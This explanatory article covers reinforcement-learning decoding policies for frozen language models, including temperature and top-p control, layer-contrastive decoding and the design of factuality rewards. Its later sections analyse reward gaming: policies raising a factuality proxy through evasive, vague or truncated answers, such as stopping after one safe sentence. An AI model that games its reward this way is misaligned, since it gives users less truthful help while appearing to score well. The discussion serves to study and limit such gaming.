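# Reinforcement learning for decoding control in language models: training, evaluation and the gaming of factuality rewards

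## What a decoding policy is and where reinforcement learning enters

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Most people who run language models choose one rule in advance and keep it for every prompt. A decoding policy is a small trained function that chooses the rule as the model generates text. One way to train this function is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. The language model's own weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout, so researchers call the model frozen.

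### One sentence, token by token

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". Strictly speaking, the model's last layer puts out raw scores, called logits, and the probabilities come one step later. Say the logits are 2 for "Canberra", 1 for "Sydney" and 0 for "Melbourne", and ignore the tens of thousands of other tokens. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, written τ, is a positive number that divides the logits beforehand. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the combined formula, in which $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$:

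$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

For the three cities it gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Logit | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Sampling the next token from these probabilities gives the wrong city 13% of the time at temperature 0.5, about a third of the time at 1, and half the time at 2. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature τ approaches zero, always takes the most probable token, which here is "Canberra".

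Temperature sets how closely the text follows the model's ranking of possible tokens, whether or not that ranking is right. In *Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations*, Chang, Cohen and Sung (2023) write temperature sampling as the model's probabilities raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescaled to add up to 1. Raising positive numbers to a positive power never changes their order. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney" a logit of 2, "Canberra" a logit of 1 and a third candidate a logit of 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the probability of "Sydney", the wrong answer, from 67% to 87%.

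Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, cuts off the least probable tokens instead. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes it as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescaling those probabilities and drawing from the set. In the example, a p of 0.85 keeps one city at temperature 0.5, two at temperature 1 and all three at temperature 2. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens whatever the shape of the distribution, so a fixed k can be too strict at one step and too loose at the next.

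Wang and colleagues also point out that greedy decoding can miss a better sentence by picking the most probable token at each step, because a highly probable word may come after an improbable one. Each pick changes the text from which the model computes all later probabilities. Reinforcement learning deals with problems like this, where early choices affect later ones.

### The terms

A state is the situation in which a decision is made, and an action is one of the options available in that state. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A reward is a number that scores what happened. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) sets out the usual way to apply these terms to text generation, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model.

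A decoding policy needs a different assignment of roles. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as part of the environment that the policy acts on. In the example, the action is "use temperature 0.5" and the environment returns "Canberra". The policy influences only the odds of drawing each city, so it has to learn from rewards that depend partly on luck.

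The return is the sum of the rewards over one complete text. Some researchers multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Chang and colleagues set γ to 1 and give a reward only at the end, so the return is the final reward. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a γ of 0.99, which reduces a reward 500 tokens away to 0.7% of its size.

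A value function gives the expected return from a state if a given policy makes the remaining choices. When the final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success, as Chang and colleagues show. Suppose the sentence about Australia needs one more word and earns 1 only if that word is "Canberra". Before the word is chosen, the value is 0.665 under a policy that always uses temperature 1 and 0.867 under one that always uses 0.5. If the word is "Sydney", the value becomes 0 under both policies. Training a decoding policy means searching for choices that raise the expected return, averaged over many prompts.

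### One choice per prompt, or one per token

The simplest decoding policy chooses a setting once, based on the prompt, and the model writes the whole answer under that setting before any reward arrives. In reinforcement learning, this is a contextual bandit problem, because each context (the prompt) has one action (the setting) and one reward, with no later state for the action to affect.

An early policy of this type appears in *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which modifies beam search. Beam search keeps the K most probable partial texts at each step and extends all of them, but the surviving texts tend to be nearly identical. Li and colleagues therefore ranked the continuations of each partial text and subtracted γk′ from the score of the continuation with rank k′. This penalizes the second and third choices for one partial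 text more than the first choices for others. Here γ is a diversity rate, not the discount factor used in reinforcement learning.

The best rate γ varies from input to input, and a rate that is too high does harm. A policy network therefore chose γ from a list, for instance the 21 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The network mapped the input to a probability for each value. The program drew one value, ran beam search with it, and took the evaluation score of the chosen output as the reward. For dialogue and translation, that score was BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text. REINFORCE trained the network by making a choice more probable when its reward R exceeded a predicted baseline b, following the gradient $(R-b)\nabla\log\pi$. The weights of the text-generating model stayed fixed. Training used around 100,000 examples and took roughly a day.

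The gains were modest. On film dialogue, with a second scoring pass over the candidates, BLEU scores were 1.88 for standard beam search, 2.21 with a fixed diversity rate and 2.32 with the learned rate. The fixed rate thus accounted for three quarters of the gain. In English-to-German translation the corresponding scores were 21.5, 22.1 and 22.4. For summarisation, Li and colleagues saw a difference of about 0.3 points on ROUGE, another overlap score, and omitted the detailed results. They explained that the inputs were all news articles and so similar that one well-tuned rate already suited them. Human judges preferred the learned version to standard beam search in 62% of comparisons and preferred standard beam search in 16%, but this does not show whether learning the rate improved on fixing it. A policy that chooses settings for each prompt can beat a static baseline (one tuned setting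 used for every prompt) only to the extent that prompts need different settings.

Later systems choose decoding settings at each token. Su and colleagues describe two earlier examples, a 2024 decoder by Dhuliawala and colleagues that learns from preference data to pick a temperature, and a 2025 system called AutoDeco that predicts both temperature and top-p. Choosing at every token makes the problem a Markov decision process, in which each action affects the next state. For example, a high temperature at the tenth token may produce a word that makes the eleventh choice harder. Su and colleagues call their version partially observable because the policy receives only the number of tokens remaining and a compressed summary of the model's internal activity.

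They built both types on the same frozen models. The per-prompt policy chose among six sampling configurations, and the per-token policy chose among temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.25. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small open model Qwen3-4B solved 72.1% at the first attempt under the best fixed setting and 74.2% with the per-prompt policy when some of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Without such prompts, the figures were 71.7% and 72.9%. These gains are about as large as the figures' margins of error. Compared with greedy decoding, the per-token policy raised accuracy from 71.3% to 80.8% in one setting and from 72.1% to 82.3% in the other. The per-token gains are much larger, but the difference can't be attributed to token-level choice alone because the two experiments used different action sets and baselines.

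Learning is harder when the policy chooses at every token than when it chooses once per prompt. Six options per prompt are easy to compare, but four options at each of 500 tokens make $4^{500}$ possible sequences of actions, and the single reward at the end does not show which of the 500 choices led to it.

### Three places to apply the reward

Most reinforcement learning on language models adjusts the model's weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a learned function that scores text and stands in for human judgement, and then adjust the weights so that the language model's text scores higher. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can use a verifiable reward instead. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses "model" and "policy"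 interchangeably in this setting.

Changing the weights allows the widest range of changes to the output, since training can make the model prefer tokens it used to rank low. It also adds no computation when the model generates text. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out the drawback that the reward is fixed during training. Anyone who wants a different balance between, say, helpfulness and length has to train again. Undoing the change requires a stored copy of the old weights.

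**A learned score on candidate tokens.** Mudgal and colleagues leave the weights alone and train a second network, the prefix scorer, to estimate the value of an unfinished text: the reward to expect if the frozen model completes it. At each step the program combines the two. If $p(z)$ is the model's probability for token $z$ and $V(z)$ the scorer's estimate for the text with $z$ added, the new probability is proportional to

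$$p(z)\,e^{\lambda V(z)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the scorer. They prove that this is the best available trade between a higher expected reward and a small departure from the model's own distribution at each token. Unlike temperature, it can reorder tokens. Take the faulty model above, with "Sydney" at 2 and "Canberra" at 1. If the scorer gives "Canberra" a value of 1 and the others 0, then λ = 2 lifts the probability of "Canberra" from 0.245 to 0.705.

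Guiding decoding with a reward model requires running a second network at every step. According to *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), re-reading the whole text for each of $k$ candidates over $m$ steps means processing on the order of $km^2$ tokens, and its method avoids most of this by reusing earlier computations. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) contrasts scorers that need $k$ calls for $k$ candidates with scorers that rate them all in one pass. *GenARM* (2024) notes that reward models built for complete answers misjudge partial ones, and that completing every candidate before scoring it makes generation much slower.

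Mudgal and colleagues train their scorer on partial texts for this reason, but on held-out pairs of dialogue responses it still picked the preferred one only 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model it learned from. Token-by-token control improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little, and choosing among sampled blocks of text worked better. However, the scorer worked with other models in the same family without retraining, and several scorers could be mixed while the model was running. Setting λ to zero restores the original model exactly.

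**The choice of decoding action.** Here the reward trains only the function that picks a decoding setting, such as temperature or top-p. Su and colleagues use a three-layer network that works from activations the language model has already computed, and Bhardwaj and colleagues use one with two layers of modest size. Neither needs another language model to score candidates, so the extra computation per token should be small. Training takes more computation, because each reward requires a finished answer. A user can easily undo the change by going back to a fixed setting. The policy may not work with another language model, though, because it was trained on one model's internal activations.

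A decoding policy also has the narrowest reach. If it controls only the temperature, it cannot make a token more likely than one the model ranks higher. It can only make sampling more or less random at each step. Layer contrasting can change the ranking, because it favours tokens whose probability grows between an early and a late layer of the model. But it still relies on what the frozen model already computes, so if nothing in the model's activations favours the right answer, a different decoding action will not supply it.

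The boundaries are not always sharp. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a temperature policy and the language model together on the same task reward. The policy learns a decoding action, but training also changes the model's weights, so turning the policy off does not restore the original model.

### When the reward is meant to track truth

Su and colleagues could use mathematics and programming problems because a program can check the answers, but no such check exists for a paragraph about a historical figure. Language models are prone to hallucination, meaning they produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to models sometimes following surface patterns of language instead of facts from their training data.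 Since each token depends on the ones before it, an early error can lead to more. Their decoding policy switches layer contrasting on or off at each token to limit these errors.

A factuality reward is meant to rise with the truth of a text's claims. Checking every claim in every training text by hand would take far too much work, so the reward usually comes from something easier to obtain, such as labels on a sample of text or another model's scores. The reward is therefore a proxy for the target, which here is truth, and training uses only the proxy.

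A reward and the quality it stands for can diverge in ordinary cases. On TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that people often answer wrongly, Zhang and colleagues note that a model can get a high truthfulness score by replying "I have no comment". They therefore multiply truthfulness by informativeness, which measures how much of the requested information the answer supplies. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' work on summarisation, the reward combined overlap with a reference summary and terms for length, coverage, repetition and ending with a full stop. On book chapters, their policy raised the score of a two-billion-parameter model from 0.147 under greedy decoding to 0.277, but that score is the training reward itself. When they trained and scored on overlap alone, using scientific articles, the policy scored 0.169 and a fixed temperature scored 0.170. The book-chapter result shows that the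 policy learned to raise its reward, but it is much weaker evidence that readers would find the summaries better.

Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy in a way that does not raise the target. It requires no intent, only that such a way exists, and it can happen even when the model is frozen. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that a decoder that searches only for the highest reward, without being tied to the model's own distribution, can settle on unnatural text that scores well. A policy limited to a few temperatures has less room to game the reward because the frozen model might have written any of its outputs anyway, but those outputs can still include vague, evasive and very short answers.

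A factuality scorer is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are true. A scorer can rank claims quite well and still be miscalibrated, for instance by scoring everything too high. Miscalibration matters most when it differs between types of claim. If claims of one type score 0.9 but are true only 60% of the time, while claims of another type score 0.7 and are true 70% of the time, a policy trained on the score will steer the text towards the less reliable type.

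## Choosing the decoding actions and what the policy sees

Before training starts, the designer of a decoding policy has to choose the actions the policy can take and the information it receives for each action. Training optimizes how the policy uses them but can't add an action or input that the designer left out. Most published policies choose among sampling settings such as temperature, but one built to reduce hallucination decides when to use layer contrasting.

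### Layer contrasting step by step

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, about 32 in a small model. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers for each position in the text, and an output head turns the last layer's hidden state into logits. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) also applies this output head to earlier layers, which gives next-token probabilities for each of them. This needs no extra training, because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives and the numbers change gradually through the stack.

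DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, favours tokens whose probability climbs in the model's later layers. The paper's example is the capital of the state of Washington. The probability of "Olympia", the right answer, climbs in the later layers, while that of "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, stays about the same from layer to layer.

Let $p_{\text{early}}$ and $p_{\text{late}}$ be the probabilities from an early layer and from the last one. DoLa first discards every token whose late probability is less than a fraction α of the highest late probability. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1. Each surviving token $v$ gets the score

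$$s(v)=\log\frac{p_{\text{late}}(v)}{p_{\text{early}}(v)}$$

and softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. Exponentiating undoes the logarithm, so each survivor's new probability is proportional to its ratio of late to early probability.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and three of its candidate tokens have these invented probabilities:

| Token | Early | Late | Ratio | Log ratio | New probability, no cut-off | New probability, α = 0.1 |
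|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Vienna | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would pick "Sydney". Contrasting the layers picks "Canberra" instead, because its probability quadrupled between them while that of "Sydney" barely changed. Without the cut-off, "Vienna" would take 80% of the probability because it grew twentyfold from almost nothing. The cut-off excludes it because its probability in the later layer is 0.02, below the threshold of 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055.

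The cut-off also protects easy tokens. If both layers give "the" a probability of 0.99, its ratio is only 1, so without the cut-off any token whose probability rose slightly between the layers would rank above it. But no other token can have a late probability above 0.01, so with α at 0.1 the cut-off removes them all. At that setting, contrasting can't change the top choice once its late probability passes about 0.91, because all the other tokens together then have less than a tenth of that probability.

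DoLa chooses the early layer separately for each token. From a set of candidate layers, it takes the one whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's, as measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In a 32-layer model, Chuang and colleagues found that this divergence stayed high until the last few layers for names and dates such as "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but became very small from the middle layers on for function words and words copied from the question. They took this to suggest that the model settles easy tokens early and is still adding factual information near the end.

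The method still requires some tuning by hand. It divides the model's layers into two to four blocks, depending on how many there are, and the block that supplies the candidate layers is chosen using validation data. Using a single early layer for all tokens was also possible, but it required a longer search, and the best layer changed with the data. The method also penalizes repeated words, because contrasting layers sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

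A token's probability can grow between layers because the later layers add something false, such as a popular misconception, and the same formula would then amplify it. The early layers may also contribute little. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *PruneCD* that logits taken from early layers tend to be flat and give little meaningful contrast. If the early probabilities were completely flat, every ratio would be proportional to the late probability, and DoLa would return the model's ordinary ranking with the least likely tokens removed. Choosing the layer that differs most from the last one may even favour flat layers, since a flat distribution is very different from a peaked one. Yu and colleagues therefore made their weaker comparison model by removing layers from the full one.

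The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a more general form of contrasting with an adjustable strength. Writing the strength as β, the new probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{late}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{late}}(v)}{p_{\text{early}}(v)}\right)^{\beta}$$

A strength of β = 0 leaves the model unchanged. At β = 1 and with no cut-off, "Canberra" gets 61%, "Sydney" 23% and "Vienna" 15%. The late probability now also counts on its own, which keeps the probability of "Vienna" down. A policy could choose β from a range, but the best-known learned version has only two options.

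### Switching layer contrasting on and off

Zhang and colleagues turned DoLa into an action. Their system, Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding or ActLCD, chooses $a_t=1$ to apply contrasting at token $t$ and $a_t=0$ to leave it off. The preprint's text and formulas disagree about which symbol stands for the early layer. With the layers named directly, the score is

$$s_t(v)=\log p_{\text{late}}(v)-a_t\log p_{\text{early}}(v)$$

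and the cut-off applies only when the switch is on. In the Australian example, greedy decoding on this score gives "Sydney" with the switch off and "Canberra" with it on.

The case for a switch is that contrasting can do harm when the model has no fact to recall. Zhang and colleagues describe a mathematics problem in which the first sentence of the answer only needed to restate the question, but DoLa pushed the model into calculating immediately.

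They also tried replacing the learned policy with a simple rule that turned contrasting on whenever the model's confidence was above a threshold. At all three thresholds they tested, the rule did worse than greedy decoding for four of five models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. This was perhaps not the most promising rule, because if confidence means the probability of the top token, and α is 0.1 as in DoLa, a high threshold turns contrasting on mostly where it can change little. The result does not show whether the opposite rule, contrasting when the model is unsure, would work.

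ActLCD learns only when to contrast layers. It still relies on validation data to choose whether the early layer comes from the lower or upper half of the stack, and the better half varied between models even on the same task.

### Menus and ranges of sampling settings

Su and colleagues drew the six settings for their per-prompt policy from a pool of 180. The pool contained every combination of five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.25, four options for top-k, three for top-p and three for min-p, with "off" among the options for each truncation rule. Min-p sampling keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, which is the same test as DoLa's cut-off.

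For mathematics, the resulting decoding options range from a temperature of 0.75 with two truncation rules to 1.25 with none. The researchers' per-token policy varies only the temperature. They report that changing top-k or top-p at every token made the policy harder to interpret and produced no qualitatively different behaviour.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use continuous ranges. At each token, their network outputs a bell curve for each of two raw numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the program draws a value from each curve. The sigmoid function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and rescaling then gives the settings:

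$$\tau=0.2+\sigma(u_1),\qquad p=0.8+0.2\,\sigma(u_2)$$

Raw values of zero give a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The temperature stays between 0.2 and 1.2, and top-p between 0.8 and 1, whatever the raw values are. This range excludes greedy decoding, but top-p sampling has the same effect when the top token's probability after temperature scaling is at least $p$, because it then removes all the other tokens.

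A continuous range suits settings with smooth effects, because what the policy learns about a temperature of 0.70 also applies to 0.71. A menu can include rules that have no natural order, such as sampling at temperature 1 from only the five most probable tokens. It also gives the policy fewer options to explore.

AutoDeco, introduced in *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), predicts the same two settings without reinforcement learning. It adds two small networks, called controller heads, to a frozen model. At each token, one head predicts a temperature from the hidden state, and the other predicts top-p from the hidden state and that temperature. The heads add 1–2% to generation time. Su and colleagues describe the training as preference modelling, but according to the AutoDeco paper, training adjusts the two heads to lower a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm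 of the probability given to the next token of a reference answer.

Ordinary top-p sampling gives no gradient for learning $p$, because a small change in $p$ either has no effect or removes a token completely. During training, AutoDeco therefore reduces the probability of tokens beyond the threshold instead of removing them. It sorts the tokens by probability and computes the cumulative probability $c$ at each one. If $c$ exceeds the predicted $p$, it multiplies the token's probability by $e^{-30(c-p)}$, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Before rescaling, a token 0.02 past the threshold keeps 55% of its probability, and one 0.1 past it keeps 5%.

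Training the head to predict reference tokens also biases the temperatures it sets. When the model's top choice already matches the reference, the loss is lowest at a temperature near zero. This is true of many tokens, so the head learns to set temperatures too low. When the reference token is unlikely, the loss can push the temperature far too high. To counter these biases, AutoDeco randomly excludes a large share of the easy positions (60%, for example) from the loss and gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns a reasonably high probability.

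This training signal arrives at every token, so it is much easier to learn from than a single reward at the end. But a per-token loss of this kind measures agreement with a reference text and doesn't capture whether a whole answer is true. That is the main reason to use reinforcement learning instead.

### Choosing a menu by coverage

The obvious way to shorten a list of 180 settings to six is to keep the six with the highest average scores. They are likely to be near-duplicates that succeed and fail on the same prompts, which leaves the policy with little to choose between. Su and colleagues instead look for a set of settings $S$ that maximises

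$$F(S)=\sum_{x}\max_{s\in S}R(x,s)$$

where $R(x,s)$ is the reward for prompt $x$ under setting $s$. Each prompt counts at the reward of whichever setting in the set handles it best. Checking every possible set of six would take too long, so the program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the setting that raises $F$ the most. This is a greedy search, which has nothing to do with greedy decoding apart from the name.

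Take three settings and four prompts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Setting | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: temperature 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B: temperature 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C: temperature 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The search starts with A, which solves three prompts. Adding B gains nothing, because A already solves both prompts that B solves. Adding C gains prompt 4, so the best pair is A and C, with an $F$ of 4. Picking the two highest totals would give A and B, with an $F$ of 3. Adding a setting never lowers $F$, and the gain from adding any given setting never increases as the set grows. For functions with these properties, the greedy search always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

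The coverage score is an upper limit because it assumes a perfect choice for every prompt. A policy choosing between A and C at random would solve two of the four prompts on average, while A alone solves three. Suppose a trained policy correctly picks C for prompt 4 with probability $r$, and wrongly picks it for each of the others with probability $w$. It solves $3(1-w)+r$ prompts on average, which beats A only if $r$ is more than three times $w$. A specialised setting such as C is therefore worth including only if the policy's inputs indicate when to use it.

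Luck can also inflate the score. Su and colleagues define each reward as a single success or failure, but the same setting can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If two identical settings each solve a prompt half the time and get one attempt each, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, but no policy choosing between them can do better than 50%. This effect probably favours high temperatures, whose results vary more, and five of the six settings selected for mathematics have a temperature of 1 or higher. Averaging several attempts for each prompt and setting would reduce the problem.

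### What the policy receives

The inputs differ more between systems than the actions do.

| Policy | When it acts | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, per prompt | Once | Hidden-state summary of the prompt; number of answers it may sample |
| Su and colleagues, per token | Every token | Current hidden state; number of tokens remaining |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Every token | Averaged hidden states; 50 highest logits; text length so far; entropy |
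| Zhang and colleagues, ActLCD | Every token | Hidden states and logits from several layers |
| Wang and colleagues, AutoDeco | Every token | Current hidden state |

The simplest summary of the model's uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$. Dividing it by its largest possible value puts it on a scale from 0, when one token has all the probability, to 1, when all tokens are equally likely. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three cities, the scaled entropy is 0.76.

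That figure is the same whether the logit of 2 belongs to "Canberra" or to "Sydney". Entropy measures how unsure the model is, so it can't show when the model is confidently wrong. The 50 highest logits describe the distribution in more detail, such as whether there are two close candidates or many weak ones. But if the policy receives them as a sorted list without the tokens' identities, it still can't detect a confident error.

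Hidden states contain much more information, including the topic, the type of question and the stage the answer has reached. To test the value of this information, Su and colleagues trained a per-token policy on entropy alone. It solved about 72% of validation problems, close to fixed decoding, while the full policy solved more than 80%. The full policy tended to make low-entropy tokens nearly deterministic and to leave more randomness at high-entropy ones, but they found no single rule that explained when it switched.

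AutoDeco also suggests that hidden states carry useful information. When prompted for low-diversity output, its heads lowered the predicted temperature by 0.11 and top-p by 0.06 on average, although they had not been trained on such requests. After further training on such instructions, their predictions moved in the requested direction more than 95% of the time.

What the policy sees also depends on how the system summarises the hidden states. Bhardwaj and colleagues average them, so after 500 tokens the current position makes up only a five-hundredth of the average. Su and colleagues use only the current hidden state, which avoids diluting the information about the immediate choice. ActLCD takes inputs from several layers, which suits an action that depends on how the layers differ.

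With a fixed length limit, the remaining budget can be calculated from the length of the text so far, and vice versa. When the limit varies between requests, it can't, so a policy whose only input is that 400 tokens have been written can't determine whether to start wrapping up. For the per-prompt policy, the budget is the number of complete answers it may sample. If one correct answer out of eight is enough, variety is valuable. A setting that succeeds 30% of the time on each independent attempt produces at least one success in eight attempts 94% of the time, whereas greedy decoding would give the same answer eight times.

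### Diffusion models: choosing the order

Diffusion language models need a different kind of action because they don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, proposes a token for every blank at once, and fills in the answer over several passes. Tokens already filled in serve as context for the next pass, so the order in which the model fills them in affects the result.

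Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, trained a policy of about 600,000 parameters to control this order for a frozen model with eight billion. On each pass, the policy decides whether each position will be visible or blank on the next pass. It can reveal the model's proposal for a blank position, or blank out a visible one so that the model can predict its token again. The revealed token is always the model's most probable proposal at that moment, and the policy never chooses it.

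For each position, the policy receives two measures of confidence, along with whether the position is blank and how far decoding has progressed. Suppose "Sydney" is visible, but after more of the answer has appeared, the model gives it a probability of 0.2 and gives "Canberra" 0.7. The first measure is the log-odds of the visible token, log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The second compares its probability with that of the most probable alternative, log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25, and is negative when the alternative is now more probable. Unlike hidden states, these two measures mean the same thing in any masked diffusion model, and the TIPS policy also worked on a second model without retraining.

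When the policy was free to decide how many positions to reveal, it learned to leave most of them blank until the final pass. The model therefore could not build on its own earlier tokens, and accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues fixed the pace to prevent this. After $t$ of $T$ passes, the expected share of visible positions is $(t/T)^{e^{\gamma}}$, where γ sets how slowly the answer appears at first. With the γ of about 0.145 that they used for whole answers, around 115 of 256 positions are visible halfway through. The program meets this target by raising or lowering the policy's scores for all positions by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. The policy still decides which positions to reveal, but it can no longer leave most of them until the final pass.

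### What the action set allows

Temperature doesn't change the order in which the model ranks tokens, so the second-ranked token can't have a probability above one half. If the model ranks "Sydney" above "Canberra" when it names the city, a temperature policy can give "Canberra" at most an even chance. Changing the temperature earlier in the answer may still help, because a different sentence there could lead the model to rank "Canberra" first.

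Layer contrasting can move "Canberra" into first place only if its late-layer probability meets the cut-off. With α at 0.1 and "Sydney" at 0.55, the cut-off is 0.055, so a probability of 0.05 would rule out "Canberra" however fast it had grown. Lowering α would let the method promote less probable answers, but it would also let in more tokens like "Vienna". No value of α can supply a fact the model doesn't know, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ActLCD still produces hallucinations, particularly in such cases.

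The same limits apply to reward gaming. Suppose a factuality reward gives evasive answers higher scores, and the model has three openings, an evasive one with a probability of 0.4 and two informative ones with 0.3 each. A temperature policy can make the evasive opening certain by choosing greedy decoding. If the evasive opening ranked second, the policy could not raise its probability above one half. A narrow action set therefore limits this kind of gaming only when the evasive opening is not already the most probable. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that explicit limits on the actions make a policy easier to monitor and constrain. That is reasonable, but their experiments did not test whether the limits prevent gaming.

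Adding actions gives the policy more ways to reach both good and bad results. Su and colleagues suggest an action that stops the text early, which would save computation on problems the model has already solved. Under a reward that only penalises false claims, the policy could use the same action to stop after one safe sentence. Leaving the action out removes the most direct way to shorten an answer, but the policy keeps some control over length. The end-of-text marker is a token with a probability, so temperature and layer contrasting can both affect how soon the model produces it.

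## Building the training signal

After fixing the actions and inputs, the designer needs a reward that rises when the policy chooses well. Truthfulness is hard to score with limited resources. Researchers have used four main signals, which differ in the resources each score requires, how often a score arrives during an answer (density), and what errors the signal makes.

| Signal | Cost | Density | Typical error |
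|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | Almost nothing, given a stored correct answer | One score per answer | Full reward for a right answer with false reasoning |
| Hand-built composite score | Almost nothing, given a reference text | One score per answer, on a continuous scale | High scores for false text that resembles the reference |
| Token labels | A call to a strong model for each wrong training answer | One label per token | Labels locate false words but not the action that would fix them |
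| Claim-by-claim scorer | Many model calls and searches per answer | One verdict per claim, usually averaged over the answer | Missed claims, poor evidence or wrong verdicts |

### Checking the final answer

An automatic check of the final answer, like the one Su and colleagues used for mathematics and programming, is rarely wrong about the result but does not assess the rest of the text. If a model is asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and replies "No, the capital is Melbourne", it gets the full reward because "No" is correct, even though the claim about Melbourne is false.

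A reward of 1 or 0 at the end also gives the policy little to learn from when success is rare. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, analyse a model that answers correctly with probability $p$. With a simple REINFORCE update and no baseline, every wrong answer produces an update of zero, so all the learning comes from the correct ones. They show that the variance of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and call it extremely high when $p$ is small. Strictly, the variance shrinks along with $p$, but the average update shrinks faster. In their simplified setting, the standard deviation divided by the size of the average update is

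$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

This is 1 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when one in a hundred is.

A decoding policy often starts from a better position because the frozen model can already solve many of the problems. But the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all the settings it can choose from fail or all of them succeed.

Li and Ng suspect that rewarding only the final answer encourages hallucination. They found that language models with extensive training in reasoning hallucinated more on three benchmarks than models without it. They also read DeepSeek-R1's answers to 200 questions that this reasoning model got wrong and DeepSeek-V3 got right, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the models differ in more than their reward and the 200 questions included only ones that the reasoning model got wrong.

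### A composite score for summaries

A summary has no single correct answer, so designers often add up several measurable features of good summaries. Bhardwaj and colleagues used these five:

| Component | Weight | What the program measures |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.5 | Words shared with a reference summary, in the same order |
| Length penalty | 0.2 | Distance from an ideal length, which depends on the source |
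| Coverage bonus | 0.1, with a cap | Overlap with source words of more than four characters |
| Repetition penalty | Not stated | Whether more than 30% of the words repeat |
| Completeness penalty | 0.05 | Whether sentence-ending punctuation is missing |

The program then rescales the total linearly to lie between 0 and 1.

None of these terms compares the meaning of the summary with that of the source. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, allowing gaps. F1 combines the share of each text that this sequence covers. Suppose the reference is "The council rejected the plan in March." The false summary "The council approved the plan in March" shares six of its seven words in order, so its F1 is 0.86 and it earns 0.43 of the available 0.5. The true summary "In March, councillors voted against the plan" also has seven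 words but shares only two in order, so its F1 is 0.29 and it earns 0.14.

The other terms don't correct this, because both summaries are the same length, have a full stop, and repeat few or no words. The repetition rule could also penalise good writing. Depending on how the program counts, words such as "the" and "of" may be enough to push an ordinary long paragraph past 30%.

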